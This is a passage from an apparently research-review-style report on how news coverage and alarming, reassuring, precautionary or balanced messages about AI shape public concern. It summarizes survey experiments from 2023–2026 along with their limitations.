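The morals of North American stories were more often about skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while those of stories from the other regions were more often about development, prosperity, progress and cooperation. The share of annotations with at least one cautionary keyword was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than elsewhere.

North American news organizations were more negative than those in other regions whether or not they were writing about AI, so their tone on AI does not show that their journalists are unusually worried about it. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same searches but were not really about AI (some only mentioned Air India). Among these, 40.8% of the North American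 articles were negative, a higher share than for AI, against 14.9% to 24.5% elsewhere.

When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. The remaining gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper accounted for it. This adjustment may go too far. A story about a greedy company misusing AI is likely to count as negative *because of* its moral, so holding tone constant removes some of the caution the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison with articles on other subjects avoids this problem, and its result is in the same direction.

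North American news stories about AI were most negative when they involved politics, the media, entertainment or law, and generally more positive when they involved health care, computer chips, retail or finance.

Newspapers also carry arguments about what to do about AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, along with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found three recurring disputes: whether people design AI systems or the systems' abilities emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development. A reader can follow the third dispute without learning about any particular harm.

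All three collections end in 2024, so they can't show how the press has covered AI in the past two years.

### Does more coverage mean more worry?

In the early 1980s Allan Mazur, an American sociologist, proposed that heavy news coverage of a technology turns people against it, largely regardless of what the coverage says. *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) quotes his conclusion that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias." On this view, a hundred reassuring newspaper articles about nuclear power would increase opposition to it, perhaps because readers take so much discussion as a sign that something must be wrong.

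If Mazur were right, even an accurate and calming explainer episode could backfire by adding to the volume of coverage. But his evidence was indirect. He compared the amount of coverage each year with signs of public hostility, such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters, and found that they rose together.

Coverage and hostility could rise together without coverage causing the hostility. Reporters cover large demonstrations, so hostility can cause coverage. An accident can also cause both, as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. And yearly totals can't be used to tell whether the people who marched had read the articles.

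Comparing countries has similar problems. In *Worlds apart?*, Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999) asked why genetically modified food troubled Europeans so much more than Americans. They used surveys from 1996 and 1997 and an analysis of press coverage and policy since 1984. Europe and the United States differed in coverage, policy and much else, so the difference in opinion can't be attributed to press coverage alone.

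Gutteling tested Mazur's claim using the case of biotechnology, studying media content and public reactions together, and the data did not support it. The few other tests found only a weak link between coverage and opinion, according to *Il rischio alimentare in prima pagina* (2017), a study of how the Italian press covered food risks.

American polls on AI seem to fit the hypothesis only in part. Concern jumped in 2023, just as AI became a major news subject, but millions of people also first tried a chatbot that year. Concern then stayed level through three more years of heavy coverage.

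One study got closer to showing cause and effect by following the same people over time. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked Dutch adults how many days a week they read each of 11 news titles, in print and online. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that these titles published between January and October 2023, and estimated how much of this coverage each person had come across in the four weeks before each survey. If a newspaper ran 20 articles in that time, someone who read it five days a week scored 100, and someone who read it once a week scored 20. The researchers also weighted the articles by how positive or negative they were about ChatGPT.

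Coverage made people aware of ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, an estimated 54% of people with high exposure to coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. But exposure to negative, neutral or positive coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The analysis accounted for each person's previous answer, so it was not just comparing optimists with pessimists. Over the year, people's views became slightly more positive.

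This is fairly strong evidence that coverage doesn't have a large effect, but it does little to rule out a small one. People remember their reading habits imprecisely, which tends to hide small effects. The articles were also about one chatbot in its first year, when the share of negative sentences about it was falling, so we can't infer from them what a year of extinction warnings would do.

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that media habits and political ideology predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI science. Left- and right-leaning outlets were already stressing different AI risks, but their audiences had not yet split over AI as they had over the climate, which suggests that news coverage had not strongly shaped their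 views of AI.

One dramatic event may change opinion more than months of routine articles. In 2018 and 2019, researchers surveyed people in Japan about gene editing, before and after the news that gene-edited twins had been born in China. *Increased awareness and decreased acceptance of genome-editing technology* reports that people who had seen coverage of edited embryos were 12 percentage points more likely to view the technology unfavorably in 2018, and 29 points more likely in 2019. People who had seen coverage of medical uses were more favorable in both years, which suggests that the content of coverage matters, not only its volume. However, people already interested in medical uses may have been more likely to notice those articles.

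Only random assignment can avoid this problem, and relatively few researchers have used it. Of the 251 publications on public attitudes to AI that Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analyzed news.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

The best-known claim about AI news is that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Some critics add that this suits technology companies, because regulators worried about a distant catastrophe may overlook what the companies' products do today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts the public.

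Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person in the three main groups saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group saw only headlines about existential risk, another only immediate harms, and the third only AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

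The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rise was 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June, about what would result if one reader in four moved up a single step. The June participants also answered on a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points. That is only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it could have been due to chance.

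If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares people who saw extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference this large by chance alone, corrected for the researchers' many comparisons. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
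|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

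Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, 0.42 points in May, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the only real support for the distraction claim. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The June result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, a range estimated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45. A small distracting effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

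In June, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about extinction. They rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if they took the statements literally, since nothing could have a greater impact than the end of humanity. Perhaps people find it hard to give a top rating to something they don't expect to happen.

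These experiments could not test another part of the distraction claim, that extinction warnings take resources away from work on bias or fraud. This could happen even if no reader became less concerned about either. Readers can rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, but legislatures have limited days in session, newspapers have limited front-page space, and foundations have limited money to spend. To find out, researchers would have to track hearings, budgets and the amount of news coverage each problem gets.

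### Longer articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024, another team of researchers gave Americans a full mock news article of a little over 400 words instead of five headlines. One version described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and everyday life. The other described what could go wrong in the same areas. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

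On a seven-point scale, readers of the risk article rated AI's future effects on these areas 0.80 points worse than the control group did, and readers of the benefit article rated them 0.40 points better. When asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, people moved 0.67 points toward risks after the risk article and 0.24 points toward benefits after the benefit article.

The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, strengthened the view that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI, and lowered confidence in science in general. The benefit article did not change any of these. People may react more strongly to bad news, but with only one article on each side, it's also possible that the risk article was just more persuasive.

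The real effects may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not screen the control group the same way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers were probably more attentive than the control group, so the groups differed in more than what they had read.

The length of the text seems to matter too. An earlier experiment showed people a single sentence about either the promise or the dangers of AI. Support for developing AI was 59% after the promising sentence, 55% after the threatening one and 58% among people shown neither. People scrolling through a news feed mostly see text closer in length to that sentence than to a full article.

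These questions measured people's beliefs about AI and opinions on policy minutes after they read the text, but not how worried they were.

In an online experiment with 658 Dutch participants, alarming articles about AI-generated disinformation made readers less trusting of journalism. The researchers had expected the articles to send people back to professional journalism as a reliable source. An explainer series with an episode on fake videos may need to tell viewers how to recognize reliable reporting as well as how to doubt what they see.

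### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of AI reporting often object to verbs such as "thinks" and "decides", arguing that they make a chatbot sound more capable, and perhaps more frightening, than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim with 815 Americans between January and May 2026.

Most participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or the recommendation systems behind services like Netflix. Half of these packets described the technology in humanlike terms, and half presented the same facts in mechanical terms. For example, one humanlike packet stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," while the mechanical version referred to "the mechanisms behind them." Before and after reading, participants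 answered questions about who is responsible for AI's harms, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. With the two technologies combined, results on 12 of the 13 measures favored the hypothesis that humanlike and mechanical descriptions had the same effect, and the other result was inconclusive. This is more informative than failing to find a difference, which often happens when a study is too small. Repeated exposure over years could still have an effect that one session does not.

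Hou and colleagues gave the other 97 participants excerpts from articles that openly warned of catastrophe, to check that reading could change people's views at all. Afterward, these participants had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace workers stayed about the same, and the result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the excerpts were about catastrophic risk.

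The drop in confidence in safety testing is hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the safety questions they asked after the reading were different ones, which people may answer more skeptically anyway. The change in views on AI's effect on society is more believable because that question was the same both times, although spending half an hour thinking about AI might have shifted some answers whatever the text said.

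An editor with limited time would do better to check which dangers a script describes and how likely it makes them sound than to look for verbs that make AI sound human. Accuracy is still a good reason to avoid a misleading verb.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for the AI industry to slow down. Other leaders of the largest AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 company staff had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

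As in 2023, some people saw the executives' motives as the real problem. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press put that accusation in its headline, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This coverage could have left readers worried about AI, the companies, or both.

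The Reuters/Ipsos poll allows a before-and-after comparison because it asked Americans the same question about AI's impact on society in August and again from September 17 to 20. The share who saw a negative impact rose by three points, which is within the margin of error, so the warnings may have had no effect or may have turned several million adults against AI.

Even a clear rise in worry would not have shown that the warnings caused it, because the same people were also exposed to other news that month. Pew, which has the longest-running question, had last asked it in June. A pollster could have separated the warnings' effect from that of everything else since August by showing a report of them to a random half of the September sample and nothing to the other half.

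## What alarming and reassuring information does to concern

Reading a single paragraph about AI's electricity use can sharply lower people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment. Yet in another experiment, people who read long descriptions of 16 dangers of AI ended up about as worried as people who read one sentence on each. Researchers know less about calming messages than alarming ones, partly because several quite different messages can count as reassuring.

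### Three ways to calm people

Someone who fears losing their job to AI might hear three kinds of message. A reassuring message, such as the claim that automation has so far created about as many jobs as it destroyed, gives anyone who believes it reason to think the harm is smaller than they feared. A benefit message, such as the news that AI helps doctors find tumors earlier, doesn't change the danger to the person's job. A precaution message reports that somebody is taking or recommending extra measures against a possible harm, such as the government starting a retraining program. People who hear it may feel protected, or they may conclude that the danger is real.

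Reassurance and precaution can sound alike. An official reassures people by calling the current safety limits sufficient, while announcing tighter limits is a precaution message that may make listeners wonder what was wrong with the old ones. A study of one kind of message can't show how the others work, so it matters which kind each study tested.

### Good and bad news about AI's energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared a benefit message with an alarming one. They randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to five groups of about 430. Two groups read a paragraph about how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity. Two others read that if every Google search used AI, the searches would consume as much electricity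 in a year as Ireland. The fifth group, the control, read neither message.

Everyone then rated AI's impact on four things, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

| AI's impact on | Control group's average | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Their own life | 36.8 | +3.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 |
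| Their own work | 31.4 | −2.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 |

The changes in the top row, roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, are large for the effect of reading one paragraph. Readers gave their own views rather than repeating the text. When Brodeur and colleagues asked what impact the text described, answers averaged above 70 for the good news and below −70 for the bad, while readers' own views averaged about 29 and −21.

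The bad news also worsened people's view of AI's effect on humanity, although the paragraph was only about electricity and carbon emissions. The good news did not improve that view. The drops for people's own life and work are less certain, because they were not statistically significant when Brodeur and colleagues did not adjust for differences between the groups in age, AI use and other characteristics. Without that adjustment, the drop for humanity shrank to 7.7 points but remained significant.

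These results are weaker evidence than they appear to be that bad news about AI has more effect than good news. The two changes in views on the environment would have been equal if the control group's average had been 4.4 points lower, and chance alone can shift the average of 426 such ratings by about 5 points. Chance could also explain the difference in the ratings of humanity. The mock news articles of May 2024 did suggest that bad news has more effect, since the one about risks moved readers about twice as far as the one about benefits.

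On some other questions, the good news had the larger effect. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the bad news lowered it by 6.3. The good news also made people keener on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while the bad news had no clear effect. The bad news reduced how much people expected to use chatbots in future by 9.3 points, while the good news made no difference.

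Brodeur and colleagues suggested that much of this pattern arose because each paragraph changed opinions about its own subject. The good news was about buildings and changed opinions about equipment for buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general, with ChatGPT as the example, and changed opinions about AI in general. The good news also made people somewhat more willing to pay for a chatbot, so the explanation doesn't fit perfectly. Still, the apparent asymmetry may have more to do with the subjects of the two paragraphs than with bad news having a stronger effect.

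For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test reassurance. The news that AI can make office buildings more efficient doesn't address the fear that data centers will use too much electricity. A reassuring paragraph would have addressed the Irish comparison, for example by explaining how likely it was that every Google search would use that much power. Nobody read both paragraphs, so the results can't show whether good news would have undone the effect of the bad. Participants also rated AI's impact, not how worried they were.

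Reading either paragraph lowered how informed people felt about AI and the environment by 4 to 5 points, from an average of 48.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Perhaps they had not realized how much there was to know. A viewer who feels less informed after an explainer episode may therefore have learned something.

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, attributing each kind of news to scientific research for half its readers and to a news article for the other half. This hardly mattered. Good news raised the environmental rating by 20.4 points when attributed to research and 20.7 when attributed to a news article, while bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. Among the many outcomes, the messenger made a detectable difference only to people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, which is probably a fluke. But the two versions differed by only a few words, and the journalists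 were reporting scientists' findings. Readers might well react differently to an AI company or a campaign group.

### Warnings about familiar dangers

The control group's views on AI and the environment were close to neutral, which suggests that many people had not made up their minds. Most people have already heard that AI might take jobs or spread false information, and warnings about these dangers have usually had smaller effects.

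In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that offers tools for better reasoning, surveyed 403 Americans about 16 dangers of AI. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 200 of them read a one-sentence definition of each danger. The other 203 also read a longer description with examples, such as scammers who clone a child's voice to get money from a parent. Everyone rated their concern about each danger from 0 to 4. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who had read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

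Travis M. concluded that more detail about AI's dangers does not meaningfully raise concern, but the estimate is too imprecise to show this. If an estimate of 0.14 is indistinguishable from zero, its margin of error must be at least 0.14, so the true rise could be 0.28 or more. That is as large as the biggest rise Hoes and Gilardi found after extinction headlines, on a scale of the same length.

Every group read about the dangers before rating them, so the comparison was also between more and less warning. The longer descriptions also contained some reassurance. The one on biased AI included the argument that human biases may be harder to detect and fix, and the one on AI suffering began with the point that AI is not conscious as far as anyone knows.

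Travis M. suggested that the longer descriptions may have had little effect because people already had stable views, were already too worried to become much more so, or based their concern on values as much as facts. Existing worry can't be the whole explanation, because half the participants had an average concern of 2.63 or lower out of 4.

Other results from the survey fit the idea of a stable general attitude. People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48 between ratings, though some of this may only reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Concern was unrelated to political leaning or to how much people thought they knew about AI. Women and people who considered themselves spiritual were slightly more worried, but all the personal characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern.

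The participants worried most about misinformation, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) came thirteenth. The suffering of AI systems came last, well behind everything else. As in the national polls, concern was greater for society than for people's own lives, with 43% more worried about society and only 2.4% more worried about themselves.

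Another way to strengthen a warning is to make the danger seem closer. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The first group was given a date of 2026, the second 2030 and the third 2060. A control group got no date.

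In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three groups received a warning about AI, each with a different date. Together, these groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. But an earlier date generally made people no more concerned about losing jobs to AI, and no more supportive of retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

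UC Merced's own news story blurred this distinction with its headline, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The text reports a more surprising finding, that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang thought people might have found a distant date more believable. That is plausible, since people have to believe a warning to be frightened by it. But a significant result in one group and not in the others doesn't prove that the groups differed.

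The largest of these experiments found that people can come to see AI as a bigger public problem without feeling more threatened themselves. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024. Most read a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced version combined the two. A control group read no statement.

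| Change from control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses in their reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

None of the statements significantly changed people's estimates of the chance that they would lose their own job to technology within five years. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses may also overstate how much views changed, because people can easily repeat a reason they have just read. The question about intervention is an imperfect measure of worry, because the optimistic politician also promised government action, in the form of policies to promote AI. Even a reader who was completely persuaded by the optimistic statement could have answered yes.

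When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects had faded and the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. By then Donald Trump had won the American presidential election and the German government had collapsed, so people had a lot of other politics to think about. The smaller sample would also have made a small lasting effect hard to detect.

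Warnings about jobs can have larger effects on other attitudes. Researchers in Munich and Vienna asked 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States to consider a future in which AI either destroys more jobs than it creates or creates more than it destroys. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that those who considered the job-destroying future had much less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Because the study compared two opposite futures, it doesn't show how much the gloomy one lowered trust and how much the hopeful one raised it. People may also react more strongly to a future they are asked to imagine as real than to a politician's forecast, which they can doubt.

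### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners often need to choose between warnings, which they can do without knowing whether any of them raises concern. The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilize the public to demand policies against AI's risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each.

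Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six.

This method only ranks the messages against each other, so someone alarmed by all 18 could make the same choices as someone bored by all of them. The study had no control group and did not measure concern, so its result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines modestly raise people's sense of danger.

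Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One mental health message, in which a user described AI as a good therapist that had made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to drag down its theme's average. Without it, people picked mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the poor result for extinction to people's tendency to avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers they have never experienced. Their test did not examine these explanations. People may instead have found extinction unlikely, or doubted that signing a petition would prevent it.

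The campaigning purpose limits how an explainer's makers can use the ranking, but doesn't invalidate it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, and they recommended vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be." A series that followed this advice could win attention but mislead its audience about how common such harms are, because people tend to judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind.

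### When news of precautions causes alarm

Most of the evidence on precaution messages concerns an older fear, that radiation from mobile phones and masts damages health. Scientists have not found consistent evidence of harm below official exposure limits, but many governments still advise people how to reduce their exposure.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions calm people. They gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria a short text about "electrosmog," a popular name for this radiation. Everyone read that the risks were widely debated and that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Most also read about one of three precautions: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's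 decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some places.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who read only the basic text. The difference was statistically significant for the Swiss limits and the protection of schools and hospitals, and narrowly missed significance for the commission's advice. In a second experiment, 84 people read the basic text, and some also learned that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. This information did not detectably raise their sense of threat, but it lowered their trust that public health was protected.

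In both experiments, half the participants also read a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the current protection was enough. It had no detectable effect on how threatened they felt or how much they trusted the authorities. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to admit uncertainty in an explainer, though Wiedemann and Schütz thought a single sentence might have been too weak a test.

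The first follow-up studies supported the main finding. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) again found that precautions could raise concern. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) extended the research to 3,902 students in nine countries.

The effect has been harder to find outside universities. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (2016), Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft surveyed 1,717 Australians chosen to resemble the general population in age, sex and region. People who read that the existing limits were safe rated the danger of phone radiation at 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who also read about precautions, such as using a headset, rated it at 4.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

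*Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 1,448 people in Germany and Greece, using messages about 5G networks. Precautionary advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany. The paper also summarizes a 2020 review of earlier research, which found small increases in the perceived risk of phones and masts but no significant effect on the perceived risk of the radiation they emit in general. News of precautions can therefore unintentionally raise concern, but the effect is usually small and often absent.

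Explaining why a precaution works may be riskier than just mentioning the precaution. Some of the Australians learned that distance sharply reduces exposure and that most of their exposure comes from their own phone, not from masts. Boehmert and colleagues had hoped this would calm people by showing that a headset helps, but the rating for phone calls without precautions rose from 4.55 to 5.05, while the rating for calls with precautions stayed at about 3. Many readers apparently took the explanation as new information about exposure from their own phone.

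Many AI explainers include precautions, such as advising families to agree on a code word in case someone clones a relative's voice. The phone studies suggest that such advice could make some viewers more worried about the scam. But voice-cloning fraud is an established harm, unlike radiation below the legal limits, so for viewers who had underestimated it, more worry could make their view of the risk more accurate.

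### The missing test of reassurance

No study appears to have directly tested whether people worry less about a particular AI harm after reading evidence that it is less likely or less serious than they fear.

The closest experiment is about automation and digital technology in general. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany. A majority saw these technologies as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Some participants then received scientific information indicating that automation does not reduce the total number of jobs, which lowered their concern on average.

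The effect depended on people's prior beliefs. In another version of the paper, Arntz and the same co-authors report that the information sometimes had opposite effects on different people's policy preferences and behavior. So even reassurance that works on average may have no effect on some people, or an unintended one.

This is the best evidence that reassurance can work, but it may not carry over to AI. Arntz and colleagues first circulated their study in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and they could draw on decades of data about earlier machines. Someone who thinks AI will be different because it could eventually do almost any job can accept the evidence about past automation and stay just as worried. A reassuring message about AI and jobs would have to answer that argument with much less evidence.

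The optimistic politician in the three-country experiment came fairly close to reassuring people about AI by predicting that new jobs would appear. But the politician gave no evidence for this forecast and mixed it with promises of higher productivity and government support for technology. The message slightly reduced mentions of job losses, and only among people who had been pessimistic to begin with. It did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job.

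The Australian phone study tested reassurance more cleanly because one of its groups read nothing about radiation. This group rated the danger at 4.07, slightly lower than the 4.21 among people who read that the limits were safe. The difference could be due to chance, so the text probably didn't alarm people, but there is no sign that it calmed them. Boehmert and colleagues had expected the text to raise concern, perhaps because an official statement that something is safe reminds people that someone thought it might be dangerous.

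The two results may differ because Arntz and colleagues gave people a research finding about a question most of them had already thought about, while the Australian text only repeated that the authorities considered phones safe. If so, an explainer that shows the evidence should calm people more than one that quotes an official who finds it sufficient, though neither experiment compared the two approaches.

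An experiment may soon give a more direct answer about jobs. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, on the program of an April 2026 conference, describes a test of how correcting people's beliefs about their own risk of automation affects their economic anxiety. Such corrections reassure people who had overestimated their risk and alarm those who had underestimated it, so the average effect could be close to zero even if both groups changed their minds a lot.

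### Why some effects are large and others small

The results are easier to compare as a share of each rating scale's full length.

| What people read | What they rated | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news about AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's impact on the environment | −29.4 of 200 points | 15% |
| Good news about AI and buildings (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's impact on the environment | +20.5 of 200 points | 10% |
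| Bad news about AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's impact on humanity | −10.5 of 200 points | 5% |
| Longer descriptions of 16 dangers (Travis M.) | Concern about those dangers | +0.14 of 4 points (could be chance) | 4% |
| A statement that phone radiation limits are safe (Boehmert and colleagues) | Danger of phone radiation | +0.14 of 6 points (could be chance) | 2% |

The effects differed partly because some questions matched the text more closely than others. The same paragraph about electricity lowered ratings of AI's impact on the environment by 29 points, on humanity by 10, and on people's own lives by at most 6. The pessimistic politician likewise changed what people said about the economy but not what they expected for themselves. People have other information about their own lives, so one paragraph about the world adds little to it.

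Prior knowledge probably matters as well. The comparison with Ireland's electricity use was probably new to many readers, but 66% of the control group in the three-country experiment already expected AI to reduce employment. The pessimistic statement made people mention job losses mostly if they had been optimistic before, as one would expect if a message mainly affects people who don't already believe it. Familiarity can't explain everything, though, because the longer descriptions had no clear effect even when averaged over dangers as little discussed as the suffering of AI systems.

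The choice of comparison group also makes some effects look smaller than others. Brodeur and colleagues compared people who had read a warning with people who had not. Clearer Thinking compared a long warning with a short one, and Menon and Zhang compared people who had read the same forecast with different dates. Concern did rise when they compared everyone who had read the forecast with the control group. Most of a warning's effect may come from bringing the danger to mind, and extra detail or an earlier date may add little.

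Finally, the researchers measured different things. Ratings of AI's impact on the environment reflect beliefs about the world, which people can revise as soon as they learn a relevant fact. How worried someone feels also depends on their temperament, their values and what else is going on in their life.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could write equally long warnings about a familiar danger and an unfamiliar one, then give each to a random third of participants and nothing to the rest. All participants would then report their expectations and their level of worry about each danger, about AI as a whole and about their own lives. If familiarity is the main reason for the small effects, the unfamiliar warning should raise worry as well as change beliefs. If worry is harder to change than belief, neither warning should raise worry much.

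## What counterarguments and balanced discussion do to concern

Balanced information, which gives people both the case for a fear and the case against it, has raised some people's concern and lowered other people's. When Americans read an argument that AI could destroy humanity and then a list of objections, most of those who changed their estimate of the danger lowered it. When an audience at Harvard heard a leading pessimist answer objections at an hour-long event, most of those who changed their estimate raised it. People who spend a weekend or more discussing AI with experts and each other have usually come away with a more favorable view of AI.

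### Objections without replies

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans by the research group AI Impacts. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments that AI is an existential risk, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One argument was that AI could act too fast for people to keep control of it, and another was that it could give people catastrophic new tools.

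In some of the four rounds, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the largest round, which had 500 people and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce splits like these. It ignores everyone who stayed put and treats each remaining person as a coin toss, equally likely to go up or down. For the people who saw counterarguments:

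- 28 people moved, and 7 of them moved up
- 28 coin tosses give 7 heads or fewer 0.63% of the time
- an equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.0063, or about 0.013

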